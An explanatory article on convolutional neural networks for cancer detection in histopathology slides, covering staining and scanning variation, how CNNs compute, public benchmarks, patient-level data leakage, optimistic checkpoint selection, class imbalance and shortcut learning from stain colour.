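# Convolutional networks for cancer detection in histopathology: validation performance and reliability

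## How a convolutional network reads a tissue slide

Histopathology is the diagnosis of disease by examining thin, stained slices of tissue under magnification. Doctors use it to determine whether a tumour is cancer, and of what kind. Many hospitals now scan their glass slides, and researchers have trained convolutional neural networks (CNNs) to find cancer in the scans. A CNN slides small learned filters over an image and combines their responses into a prediction. Developers usually train several networks and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions on images held back from training.

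That score counts correct answers but doesn't record what in the image led to them. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. When those differences happen to correlate with the diagnosis, a network can get part of its score from them and then fail at a hospital whose slides look different. It is hard to tell from the score whether a particular network has done this, partly because of how slides are made and partly because of the arithmetic a CNN performs on them.

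### From biopsy to digital image

Tissue starts to break down once it leaves the body, so the laboratory first fixes it, usually in formalin. *Current Developments of Artificial Intelligence in Digital Pathology* describes a routine in which small endoscopic biopsies stay in formalin for 12 to 24 hours. A machine then removes the water and soaks the tissue in molten paraffin wax. Once the wax has set, a technician cuts slices 3–5 µm (thousandths of a millimetre) thick and lays them on glass.

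A slice that thin is almost transparent, so labs routinely stain it with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin colours nuclei blue-purple, and eosin colours the rest of the cell and the material between cells pink. For *SurGen*, a public collection of 1,020 slides, technicians dipped each slide in haematoxylin, rinsed it, and then dipped it in eosin. They removed the remaining water with baths of alcohol and xylene before adding a coverslip.

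The scanner photographs the slide as thousands of small tiles, which software stitches into one whole-slide image (Wang and Odabachian, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*). Most clinical scanners work at 20× or 40× magnification. The image often exceeds 100,000 pixels on each side (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis*), and even at 20× a single file takes up 1–2 GB. Hospitals can save space with compression that discards some detail, and this compression leaves another trace of where the image came from.

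Laboratories differ at nearly all of these steps. *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Pathology* lists the delay before fixation, the fixative, the thickness of the slice and the batch of dye among the things that change how tissue looks. In *Evaluating AI-Based Mitosis Detection for Breast Carcinoma in Digital Pathology*, technicians at Bicêtre Hospital in France cut slices 3 µm thick, compared with 5 µm at the SurGen laboratory, and used a third dye, safran. They also scanned biopsies on one model of scanner and surgical specimens on another. If surgical specimens in such a department contained cancer more often than biopsies did, the scanner model alone would help predict the diagnosis.

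In *Staining normalization in histopathology*, Khan, Härkönen and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of staining by sending slices from the same blocks of colon, kidney and skin to 66 laboratories in 11 countries for routine H&E staining and holding the other steps constant. The colours varied drastically. Staining also varies within a single laboratory. *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* includes measurements by Gray and colleagues, who stained the same tissue repeatedly and found that the balance of the two dyes differed by 0.47% on average within a day and by 8.32% between days. The scanner can affect colour more than the staining does. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* plotted the colours of slides of sarcomas, which are cancers of connective tissue, and found that the images grouped largely by scanner and not by the institution that had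 stained them. A hospital's site signature is the combined trace that its processing, staining and scanning leave in its images.

### What a pathologist looks for

Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) point out in *Beyond Morphology* that colour mainly provides contrast for a human reader, and that the diagnosis comes from shape and arrangement. The pathologist checks the size and shape of the nuclei, the texture of the DNA packed inside them, and how many cells are dividing. Healthy glands form fairly orderly rings of cells around an opening, while cancerous glands crowd together, fuse or lose their shape. Other signs can include patches of dead tissue and invasion, where tumour cells have pushed into the surrounding tissue. Pathologists zoom in and out because some of these features require a close view of single nuclei and others require a much wider view of the tissue.

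### From pixels to a probability

A computer receives the slide as red, green and blue intensities for every pixel. An image of 100,000 by 100,000 pixels has ten billion pixels. *Development and Evaluation of a Deep Learning Model for Ovarian Cancer* explains that slides are cut up because graphics processors lack the memory for a standard CNN to process a whole slide at once. Software therefore discards the blank glass and divides the rest into patches, commonly 224 × 224 pixels. A ten-billion-pixel image completely covered in tissue would yield about 200,000 patches. At the resolution of the SurGen scans, 0.11 µm per pixel, each patch spans only 25 µm, enough for a few nuclei. To fit whole glands in a patch, developers use a lower magnification.

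The basic operation in a CNN is a weighted sum over a small window. Take a single colour channel, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 9 (white), and a 3 × 3 window on the right-hand edge of a nucleus, where dark pixels give way to bright ones:

```
pixels         filter
2  2  8        -1  0  1
2  3  9        -1  0  1
1  2  8        -1  0  1
```

Multiply each pixel by the weight in the same position and add up:

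(−1×2) + (0×2) + (1×8) + (−1×2) + (0×3) + (1×9) + (−1×1) + (0×2) + (1×8) = 20

On an even stretch of pink, where every pixel is 8, the same filter gives 0. A high value therefore marks a vertical edge with the dark side on the left. The program moves the filter one pixel at a time, repeating the sum until it has covered the patch. It adds a constant to each sum and replaces any negative result with zero. The output is a grid of numbers, called a feature map, that shows where in the patch the filter's pattern occurs.

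In a real network, a first-layer filter of this size spans all three colour channels and has 27 weights. Training sets these weights and can tune a filter to colour as easily as to shape. A filter with positive weights for blue and negative weights for red gives high values over anything blue-purple, including nuclei. It also responds, more weakly, to the whole of a slide from a laboratory that leaves its tissue in haematoxylin for longer.

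A layer holds dozens or hundreds of filters, and the next layer applies its own filters to the resulting maps, so edges can combine into curves and curves into the outline of a nucleus. Between some layers, a pooling step shrinks the maps, for example by keeping only the largest of every four neighbouring values (20, 3, 0 and 7 become 20). Halving the width and height five times reduces a 224 × 224-pixel patch to a 7 × 7 grid in which every value depends on a large part of the patch. According to Wang and Odabachian, early layers usually capture edges, colour gradients and textures, and deeper layers capture cell shapes and tissue architecture.

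The last layer turns the final maps into two scores, one for cancer and one for benign, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. For example, scores of 2.0 for cancer and 0.5 for benign give a cancer probability of e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5), or about 0.82, and a benign probability of about 0.18.

At the start of training these probabilities are close to useless. The program compares each one with the pathologist's label and computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. A prediction of 0.82 for cancer costs 0.20 if the patch does contain cancer and 1.70 if it is benign. Gradient descent then works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

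new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

In *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026) trained with a refinement of this rule, using 32 images at a time, a learning rate of 0.0001 and five passes through the training images. Any adjustment that makes the labels easier to predict lowers the loss, whether or not it has anything to do with disease.

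Five passes can be enough because developers seldom start from random weights. Instead, they use transfer learning: they take a network already trained to classify ImageNet, a collection of more than a million everyday photographs, replace its last layer with one that has the outputs they need, and continue training it on tissue images. This practice is widespread, but Zabihollahy, Mankaruos and colleagues (2025) warn in *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* that weights learned from photographs may not add much for pathology images, which look so different.

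Okonoda and colleagues picked four designs as among the most common, and the same names recur across the literature (the numbers count layers, except in Inception, where they give the version):

- VGG16 is a plain stack of layers with 3 × 3 filters.
- Inception V3 runs filters of several sizes side by side and joins their outputs. It takes patches of 299 pixels where the other three take 224.
- ResNet50 adds the input of each block of layers back onto the block's output, which makes very deep networks much easier to train.
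- DenseNet121 feeds each layer the outputs of all the earlier layers in its block.

### From patches to a slide verdict

A CNN of this kind scores only patches, but patients need a diagnosis for the whole biopsy. If pathologists have outlined the tumour on every training slide, the network can learn from individually labelled patches, and a simple rule (such as taking the highest patch score or the area above some score) can turn the patch scores into a result for the slide. However, most projects lack the specialist time to outline tumours on thousands of slides.

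Multiple-instance learning needs only the diagnosis of the slide as a whole. Zabihollahy and colleagues describe a slide as a bag of patches, which is positive if at least one patch contains cancer and negative if none does. Campanella and colleagues applied the method to very large slide collections in 2019. Their procedure is a loop, which *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning-Based Model Using Computed Tomography Imaging* later used for chest scans and described in detail. In each cycle, the current CNN scores every patch, and the program selects the few with the highest scores and trains the CNN on them as if each carried the slide's label. The updated CNN then starts the next cycle, and the chest-scan study ran 100 of these. Training lowers the scores of the top patches on benign slides, where they are false alarms, and raises them on cancer slides. At the end, the highest patch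 score can serve as the score for the whole slide, although Campanella and colleagues added a second, recurrent network that combines the top patches.

The method needs thousands of slides to match a network trained on outlined tumours, and the top patches may contain little or no tumour, as *Deep learning to assess microsatellite instability directly from histopathological whole slide images* notes. Such patches can let the network learn a shortcut, because the label and the shade of the stain both apply to the whole slide. If the shade correlates with the label, a patch of healthy tissue can lower the loss just as a patch of tumour can.

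CLAM, a later variant by Lu and colleagues, uses every patch instead of selecting only the top ones. A pretrained network first turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small attention module then gives each patch a weight, and a classifier works on the weighted combination. *Histopathological evaluation of abdominal aortic aneurysms with deep learning* uses the same three parts on diseased arteries, so the technique is not limited to cancer.

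Campanella's approach also became a product. Paige Prostate marks suspicious areas in prostate biopsies. It was trained on archived slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, using diagnostic reports rather than tumour outlines, according to *Paige Prostate for prostate cancer* (2021), a briefing from NICE, the body that advises England's health service. The network outputs a number, and the developer sets a threshold in advance. According to the *De Novo Summary* of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a slide counts as suspicious if its number is above the threshold and not suspicious if it is below.

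### Counting right and wrong answers

Once there is a threshold, every slide falls into one of four cells. Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, a consultancy's copy of the FDA record, gives results for 728 slides, of which 311 contained cancer. Converted from percentages back into whole slides, they look like this:

| | Suspicious | Not suspicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 294 | 17 | 311 |
| Benign | 25 | 392 | 417 |
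| Total | 319 | 409 | 728 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancerous slides the program flags (294 of 311, or 94.5%). Specificity is the share of benign slides it does not flag (392 of 417, or 94.0%). Accuracy is the share of all slides it classifies correctly (686 of 728, or 94.2%).

Accuracy means little unless it is compared with the majority-class rate, which is the accuracy of giving every slide the most common label. Here that rate is 417 of 728, or 57.3%. In the study of 16 pathologists that the FDA considered before it authorised Paige Prostate, 356 of 527 slides were benign, so calling every slide benign would have scored 67.6%. When cancer is rare, the majority-class rate can exceed the accuracy of a good program. If only 5% of slides contained cancer, and sensitivity and specificity stayed as they are in the table, accuracy would be 94.0%, while a program that never found cancer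 would score 95%.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random cancer image above a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two cancer slides score 0.9 and 0.4 and two benign slides score 0.6 and 0.1, the cancer slide scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, and the AUC is 0.75. *Unleashing the potential of digital pathology data by training computer-aided diagnosis models* cites an AUC of 0.986 that Campanella and colleagues reached with a collection of more than 30,000 prostate, breast and skin slides.

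### Shortcuts and non-biological cues

All of these measures are calculated only from scores and labels. Suppose hospital A, a cancer centre that stains its slides dark, supplies 900 cancer images and 100 benign ones, while hospital B, which has paler slides, supplies 100 cancer images and 900 benign ones. A network that only separates dark slides from pale ones will be right 90% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the same class. It will do just as well on held-back images if they come from the same two hospitals in the same proportions. At a third hospital that stains all its slides dark, it will classify every patient's tissue as cancer.

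The shade of the stain is a non-biological cue, an image property that comes from preparation or scanning rather than from the biology of the tissue. In this example it is also a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the developers want the network to detect. Kheiri and colleagues describe a similar case, in which most of a dataset's slides of one cancer type come from a single hospital with its own staining style. Al-Asi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Pathology Foundation Models*, list pen marks and stain differences among the possible shortcuts in CAMELYON16, a public set of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients.

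The two terms overlap but differ in meaning. If both hospitals had sent the same mix of cancer and benign images, the shade would still be non-biological but would not help predict the diagnosis. Colour can also be real evidence of cancer. Kheiri and colleagues point out that malignant nuclei tend to contain more DNA and take up more haematoxylin, so cancerous tissue may be bluer or darker on average in any laboratory. A network that depends on colour may therefore be responding to the disease, the laboratory, or both.

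### CNNs beside foundation models

Much current research has moved from CNNs to pathology foundation models. These are large networks, usually vision transformers, pretrained on very many unlabelled slides and then adapted to particular tasks. A transformer treats the pieces of an image as a sequence and computes relations between every pair, so it can connect distant regions directly, whereas a CNN has to build up from neighbouring pixels; *FGA-Net*, a 2026 paper on colorectal cancer images, draws this contrast. Pretraining needs no diagnoses because the training tasks are made from the images themselves. For example, Zabihollahy and colleagues mention training a network to predict the angle by which a patch has been rotated.

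Al-Asi and colleagues put the training collections at hundreds of thousands to millions of slides and place ResNet and DenseNet in the earlier generation. *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology* likewise places CNNs after hand-designed measurements and before foundation models. The newest surveys, such as *A new era in computational pathology* (Chanda, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), give much of their space to models that combine images with the text of pathology reports. All of these models still learn from slides stained and scanned in particular laboratories, and experiments are needed to determine how well they handle differences in staining and scanning.

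CNNs are still widely used. *FGA-Net* calls them the "dominant paradigm" in the field. That is hard to reconcile with the surveys if it refers to new research, but it fits everyday practice better. Okonoda and colleagues chose their four CNNs in 2026 because people use them so widely, on benchmark datasets with thousands of citations. In August 2026 *Multi‐Omics Integration Identifies a CDH3‐Associated Malignant Epithelial State and Immunosuppressive Niche*, a study of thymic tumours, processed its slides with a pretrained ResNet-50 and then CLAM.

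Products on the market also use convolutional networks. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared Galen Second Read, from the Israeli company Ibex Medical Analytics. Ibex's summary, which accompanies the clearance letter, describes the product as software derived from a deep convolutional neural network. It runs on prostate biopsies that a pathologist has already called benign. The software first checks that the scan contains enough tissue and is in focus, then scores the slide. If the score passes a preset threshold, the software flags the slide for a second look and provides a heat map of the suspicious area.

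## Benchmark scores and how they are used to choose a model

Many researchers who train CNNs to find cancer have no slides of their own, so they use public image collections called benchmarks. Benchmarks also let them compare a new network with earlier ones on the same images. A few benchmarks account for a large share of published scores. How researchers divide the images between training and testing can change a score far more than the choice of network.

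### The main public benchmarks

| Benchmark | Images | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16 | 399 lymph-node slides | Two Dutch hospitals | Breast cancer spread, or none |
| CAMELYON17 | 1,000 lymph-node slides from 200 patients | Five Dutch hospitals | Size of any spread, and a stage for each patient |
| PatchCamelyon | 327,680 patches | CAMELYON16 slides | Tumour in the centre of the patch, or none |
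| BreakHis | 7,909 breast images from 82 patients | Brazil | Benign or malignant, with eight subtypes |
| NCT-CRC-HE | 107,180 colorectal patches | Germany | Nine tissue types |
| PathMNIST | The NCT-CRC-HE patches, shrunk to as little as 28 × 28 pixels | Germany | The same nine types |
| Invasive ductal carcinoma (IDC) patches | 277,524 patches from 162 breast slides | United States | Invasive ductal carcinoma, or none |
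| PANDA | More than 10,000 prostate biopsies | The Netherlands and Sweden | Grade from 0 (benign) to 5 |

The CAMELYON16 benchmark began as a competition. McGenity, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology: a systematic review and meta-analysis*, report that it attracted 32 models and that the best reached an AUC of 0.994. Newer networks therefore have almost no room to show an improvement on this benchmark.

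PANDA was also a competition, but its entrants had to grade the cancer as well as find it. The organisers scored them with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the reference grades and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The penalty grows with the square of the error, so an error of three grades counts nine times as much as an error of one. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the competition's algorithms scored 0.862 and 0.868 on hidden slides from the United States and Europe.

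NCT-CRC-HE and PathMNIST label image patches by tissue type, with fat and blank background among the labels. Okonoda and colleagues turned PathMNIST into a cancer test by counting tumour tissue and the supporting tissue around it as cancer and the other types as cancer-free. Telling a tumour from fat is much easier than telling it from an abnormal but benign gland, so a high score on these patches is weak evidence that a model can diagnose cancer.

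Scores on BreakHis have gone down because the images were divided differently, not because networks became worse. Among the studies that *AI slipping on tiles* (Bussola, Maggio and colleagues, 2019) compares with its own results, the best accuracy was 99.3% for separating benign from malignant images and 98.5% for naming the subtype. In *A patient-aware benchmarking of CNN and transformer architectures for breast cancer histopathology* (2026), Priyanka, Narendra and Rao kept all the images of each patient together when dividing the data. They trained nine networks on the benign-or-malignant task, and all of them averaged between 91% and 93%.

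### How developers select a network

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the images into training, validation and test sets. Okonoda and colleagues used the common proportions of 80%, 10% and 10%.
2. Train a network, and save a copy of its weights (a checkpoint) after each pass through the training images.
3. Score every checkpoint on the validation set and keep the best.
4. Repeat with other settings, such as a different learning rate or magnification, and with other architectures. Keep the best of these winners.
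5. Run the chosen network on the test set, once, and report the result.

In *A histopathology image–based computer-aided classification study for oral squamous cell carcinoma*, Ren, Li and Chen (2026) trained a network to classify images of this cancer of the mouth lining. They made 200 passes through the training data, checked the network on the validation images after each one, and evaluated the best checkpoint on the test set. A single training run like this produces up to 200 candidate models.

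When patients are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation instead of one fixed split. Priyanka and colleagues divided the BreakHis patients into five groups, or folds. They trained each architecture five times, leaving out a different fold each time, and averaged the five scores. Each run made 20 passes through the training data, so they had 900 checkpoints to score across nine architectures and kept 45.

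The training loss determines the weights of each checkpoint. Developers use the validation score to make most of the remaining decisions: when to stop training, which architecture and learning rate to use, whether to correct stain colours, and often where to set the threshold between suspicious and not suspicious. Some calculate this score on images from a hospital that supplied no training data, but most published networks were chosen using images from the same source as the training set.

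Choosing the network with the highest score can favor one that relies on a shortcut. In the earlier example of two hospitals with dark and pale slides, a network that sorted by shade was right 90% of the time. Suppose another network uses the shape of the nuclei and is right 88% of the time at both hospitals. A developer who chooses by score will keep the network that sorts by shade and discard the one that would have worked at other hospitals.

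The choice of measure can also change which model scores best. In *Multi-color space image enhancement with weighted fusion and lightweight deep learning framework*, Begum and Kalaivani (2026) trained a small CNN separately on the original BreakHis images and on colour-enhanced versions. It classified 84.0% of patients correctly with the originals and 75.2% with the enhanced images. Its average AUC, however, was slightly higher with the enhanced images (0.902 against 0.895), so a developer choosing by AUC might keep the enhancement despite the lower accuracy.

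### Images of one patient in both training and test sets

BreakHis has almost 100 images per patient, taken at four magnifications from regions of tissue that pathologists selected by hand. Randomly assigning images to the training and test sets will put images from most patients in both.

At 200× magnification alone, the median patient has 21 images. If each image has an 80% chance of going into training, the chance that all 21 do is 0.8^21, or 0.9%. A typical patient therefore has about a 99% chance of having images on both sides of the split. For the patient with the fewest images, nine, the chance is still 87%.

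Two images of the same patient show the same tumour, prepared and stained in the same laboratory. If one is used for training and the other for testing, a network can label the test image correctly by recognising the patient's tissue, without having learned anything that applies to other patients. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test images reaches the network during training.

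Bussola and colleagues measured the effect by running the same experiment with both kinds of split. They fine-tuned a ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet50, and trained simple classifiers on its output. Besides the 200× images from BreakHis, they used heart tissue from people with and without heart failure, and slides of 11 healthy organs. With one of the two classifiers, test accuracy was as follows:

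| Task | Split by image | Split by patient |
|---|---|---|
| Breast: benign or malignant | 99.4% | 92.4% |
| Breast: eight subtypes | 94.0% | 64.4% |
| Heart failure or not | 97.8% | 91.5% |
| Which of 11 healthy organs | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Leakage made almost no difference when the task was easy, because recognising the patient doesn't help a network that can already tell liver from lung. It made the most difference for the eight breast subtypes in BreakHis. The dataset averages only about ten patients per subtype, which is probably too little variety for a network to learn what each subtype looks like in general, so recognising individual patients helps more.

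According to the study's abstract, leakage can inflate scores by up to 41%, a number later papers often repeat. It matches the relative increase in validation accuracy for the eight subtypes, from 67.9% with a split by patient to 95.9% with a split by image, which is a difference of 28 percentage points. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) gives the figure as 41 percentage points, which is more than any difference in accuracy in the original tables.

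A second experiment shows more directly that the networks were recognising patients. Bussola and colleagues gave each patient a random label, shared by all of that patient's images, and trained networks on those labels. Nothing in the tissue could predict a new patient's label, so a network could beat chance only by linking a test image to training images of the same patient. On the benign-or-malignant task, the Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect prediction) was −0.065, close to chance, when the images were split by patient, and 0.354 when they were split by image.

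A very high score on BreakHis does not prove leakage. When Bussola and colleagues trained their network on images of healthy organs before BreakHis, it reached 98.0% on the benign-or-malignant task even with a split by patient. But a test set with a fifth of the 82 patients has only about 16 people, so a few unusual tumours could shift such a score by several points.

Begum and Kalaivani compared the pixels of all the images in the BreakHis benchmark and found 125 exact duplicates, all malignant. They also found only 81 distinct patient identifiers in the file names, because one identifier appears under two subtypes. Both copies of each duplicated image came from the same patient, so splitting the data by patient keeps them together, whereas a random split by image can put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

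Hua and Zhou (2026), in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, checked a public collection of 1,224 images of mouth tissue and found 28 byte-identical images filed under both "normal" and "cancer". No network can classify both copies correctly except by chance. The images come from 230 patients, but the collection does not include patient identifiers, so users cannot split the images by patient. Ren and colleagues used this collection as one of their two benchmarks and divided it 7:1:2, almost certainly placing some patients in more than one set.

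The numbers in a paper sometimes suggest a leak between training and evaluation data that the text does not mention. In the tables compiled by McGenity and colleagues, a study of the IDC patches lists 194,266 for training and 83,258 for evaluation. These add up to the whole collection and split it 70:30 to within a single patch. A split by patient would be very unlikely to match that ratio so exactly, so the patches were probably assigned at random, although the counts alone cannot prove it.

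Data leakage can also affect competitions. PANDA's organisers used separate, hidden slides for the final scores, but *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* questions whether entrants separated their training and validation data by patient during development. Leakage at that stage would have affected which algorithm a team chose to submit, but not the hidden-slide score. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* points out a further risk in newer benchmarks that pair slides with text: a leaked case can include a whole written record, so a model may answer questions about the slide by recalling the text.

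Splitting by patient solves only part of the problem, because patients in the test set may still come from the same hospital as those in the training set. Splitting by hospital is a stricter test. Begum and Kalaivani split by patient throughout, but their small CNN, trained on the enhanced BreakHis images, correctly classified only 70.6% of the images in BACH, another collection of breast images.

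### The best of many checkpoints

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation score also introduces an error, even if no patient appears twice. Each score depends partly on chance, because another sample of slides would have given a slightly different one. The highest score is likely to have benefited from chance, and so to overstate how well the checkpoint performs on other slides.

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and scores them on 500 independent slides. The standard error, which is the typical size of the luck in one score, is:

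√(0.90 × 0.10 / 500) = 0.0134, or about 1.3 percentage points

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The top-scoring model will therefore score about 90 + (1.87 × 1.34) = 92.5%. On new slides from the same hospital, its score will fall back to about 90%.

Checkpoints from one training run share most of their weights and make many of the same mistakes, so their scores are not independent. If the random errors in their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the expected excess in the top score is half what it would be for independent checkpoints, and the best checkpoint scores about 91.3%. Different architectures trained separately should be less alike, so picking the best of many inflates the top score more.

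A second complication has the opposite effect. The calculation assumes 500 independent slides, but a network tends to get images from the same patient right or wrong together. Priyanka and colleagues' best network, ResNet50, averaged 92.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.35 points between folds of about 1,580 images each. If those images had been independent, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. The observed spread would be expected from about 36 independent images per fold. Some of it comes from training on different patients each time, but most of the images clearly repeat information already in the others.

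The data are too noisy to show which architecture is best. Priyanka and colleagues compared all 36 pairs of networks and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of comparisons. A developer who picked ResNet50 because it came first would be relying largely on luck. The study also appears to have used the same folds to pick the best of 20 checkpoints and to report the final accuracy, so the figures of 91–93% are probably a little high. Begum and Kalaivani chose their checkpoints on one group of patients and tested on another. Their best network, EfficientNetB0, classified 90.1% of patients correctly. The two results are not strictly comparable, because one counts images and the other counts patients, but accuracy is expected to be lower when the test patients are kept separate.

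The standard remedy is to leave the test set untouched until the last step of the procedure, which works only if nobody uses that set to choose a model. PatchCamelyon has separate validation and test sets of 32,768 patches each, but one study in McGenity and colleagues' tables lists a single held-out set of 65,536, exactly the size of the two combined. If the study's researchers also used those patches to choose their checkpoint, they had no unused data left for a final estimate.

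Even when each team behaves well, a public test set becomes less reliable as hundreds of teams compare results on it and publish the ones that came first. Small margins on small test sets are especially doubtful. On the 1,224-image mouth collection, Ren and colleagues compared 17 methods, and their own came first with 87.4%, followed by one with 85.5%. The test set had 245 images, which gives each score a standard error of about 2.1 points. Testing both methods on the same images cancels out some of that error, but a lead this small is still weak evidence that one method is better. The ±0.35 reported beside the winning score is far too small to include the uncertainty from which images happened to be in the test set.

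### Unequal classes

Benchmarks rarely have equal numbers of cancer and benign images. In BreakHis, 5,429 of the 7,909 images are malignant, so a model that labeled every image malignant would be 68.6% accurate. An accuracy of 92% is a real improvement on that, but a smaller one than it would be on a balanced benchmark, where the same model would be 50% accurate.

The second benchmark that Ren and colleagues used is much more imbalanced. Its test set has 2,037 cancer images and 301 normal ones, so a program that always answered "cancer" would be right 87.1% of the time. The best of the 17 methods was right 79.3% of the time, so all 17 were less accurate than that program.

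That judgement would be unfair, because the best method had an AUC of 0.907 and could clearly tell the two classes apart. Ren and colleagues had given the rare normal images extra weight during training. Their network found 78% of the cancers and, judging from the other reported figures, cleared roughly 87% of the normal images. The program that labels every image as cancer would clear none of them. But a developer who selected checkpoints by plain accuracy would have preferred that program, since 87.2% of the validation images were also cancer.

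Some researchers instead choose a model by its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of cancer predictions that are correct. F1 does not count benign images that a network classifies correctly, so it does not help when cancer is the larger class. On this test set, a program that always answers "cancer" would have an F1 of 93.1%, compared with 86.9% for the best method. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is a better guide here. It would be 50% for that program and about 82% for the network.

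The same network's accuracy also changes with the mix of patients. Ren and colleagues collected a further 500 images from a local hospital, 400 normal and 100 with cancer. If the network kept the same sensitivity and specificity there, its accuracy would rise from 79% to about 85%, because it classifies normal images more accurately than cancer images. A difference in accuracy between two hospitals is therefore hard to interpret without comparing sensitivity and specificity separately.

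### Systematic reviews of diagnostic accuracy

McGenity and colleagues conducted a systematic review of AI on whole-slide images of any disease, gathering every study that met fixed criteria, and a meta-analysis, which pooled the results. They searched in June 2022 and included 100 studies, most of which used CNNs, with more than 152,000 slides in total. Only 48 studies reported enough data to pool. Pooled sensitivity was 96.3% (95% confidence interval 94.1 to 97.7) and specificity was 93.3% (90.5 to 95.4).

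These figures are dated, because the review's search predates most pathology foundation models. They also overstate typical performance. The simple averages in the same review were 92% sensitivity and 89% specificity for the cancer models, and 83% and 88% for breast pathology. The headline figures come from a statistical model that estimates sensitivity and specificity together, which can give a higher result than a simple average when a few studies did badly. Test sets were often small, with a median of 113 slides among the studies that reported the number.

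McGenity and colleagues also assessed each study with QUADAS-2, a standard checklist for bias in diagnostic test research. Of the 100 studies, 99 had at least one area with a high or unclear risk of bias or doubtful relevance to practice. Among the 48 pooled studies, 42 had a high or unclear risk of bias in how they selected patients, and 33 in how they ran the AI test. Common reasons included hand-picked cases, no testing on outside data, and uncertainty about whether training and test data had been mixed. Pooling cannot correct for this, because if many of the studies used the same patients for training and testing, or reported whichever checkpoint happened to score best on the test data, the average has the same error and a misleadingly narrow confidence interval.

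Models with an external test set had higher sensitivity and specificity (95% and 92%) than models without one (91% and 87%). According to the review, however, studies with external tests often published raw data only for their internal tests, so the comparison does not show that the networks stayed as accurate on outside data. Teams with access to outside data may also have had more slides to train on.

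Later reviews are narrower. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* (2026) cites a meta-analysis for prostate pathology with a pooled sensitivity of 96% and specificity of 95%. *Assessment of spin within diagnostic accuracy meta-analyses published in top pathology journals* (2026) concludes that papers of this kind consistently overstate their findings, so it is worth reading beyond their abstracts.

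The closest successor to the 2024 review covers only colorectal cancer. In *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning models for colorectal cancer detection*, Yong, Li and colleagues (2026) searched five databases up to May 2026 and accepted only results for whole slides or patients, which excludes most of the patch benchmarks described above. They screened 2,307 records, read 158 reports in detail and found three studies that met their criteria. Those studies supplied 14 groups of patients or slides, with a pooled sensitivity of 98.2% and specificity of 95.9%.

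Twelve of the 14 groups came from a 2021 study by Wang and colleagues, and Yong and colleagues could not tell whether that study had kept its training and test data properly separate. Without that study, the estimated specificity drops to 85.1%, with a confidence interval from 44.7% to 97.6%. Only one of the three studies had a low risk of bias in every category, and it tested its network on slides from outside the development data. The network missed one of 164 cancer slides but wrongly flagged 398 of 1,254 benign ones, a specificity of 68.3%.

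## Theory: why a high validation score does not show what a model relies on

Splitting by patient prevents leakage, and an untouched test set removes most of the luck from the final estimate, but neither step removes a shortcut. The held-back slides come from the training hospitals and contain the same shortcut, so relying on it does not lower a network's score.

Adding validation images makes the score more precise, but it still estimates performance only at the same hospitals. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that shuffling examples from several sources together, as random splitting does, hides how each correlation varies between sources, which is the best clue to whether the correlation will hold in a new source.

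Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which many images of collapsed lungs also showed a tube that doctors had inserted as treatment. A network could identify collapsed lungs by detecting the tubes, and it would score well in validation because those images also contain tubes. It would then miss collapsed lungs in patients who had not yet been treated.

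### A worked example with two cues

Suppose half of all images show cancer, and each image has two cues. The tissue cue, such as the shape of the nuclei, gives the right diagnosis 90% of the time at every hospital. The colour cue is right 95% of the time at the training hospitals but 50% of the time at a new hospital, where colour is unrelated to the diagnosis. One network uses only the tissue cue, and another uses only the colour cue.

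| Where the images come from | Tissue network | Colour network |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals (validation) | 90% | 95% |
| New hospital, colour unrelated to diagnosis | 90% | 50% |
| New hospital, colour association reversed | 90% | 5% |

A developer who chooses by validation score keeps the colour network, which scores five points higher in validation but 40 points lower at the new hospital. Sampling error does not explain this choice, because with 1,000 validation images the standard error of each score is below one point. If the new hospital's cancer slides have the colour that benign slides had in training, the colour network is wrong 95% of the time. It is the better choice only at hospitals where colour indicates the correct diagnosis on more than 90% of slides.

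A real network can use both cues, but that may not help. Suppose the two cues' errors are independent within each class. In 1,000 validation images, both cues will be right in 855 and both wrong in 5. They will disagree in the other 140, with colour right in 95 and tissue in 45. The most accurate policy is to follow the colour cue whenever they disagree. A network that does this makes the same diagnoses as the colour network, and the tissue cue affects only the network's confidence.

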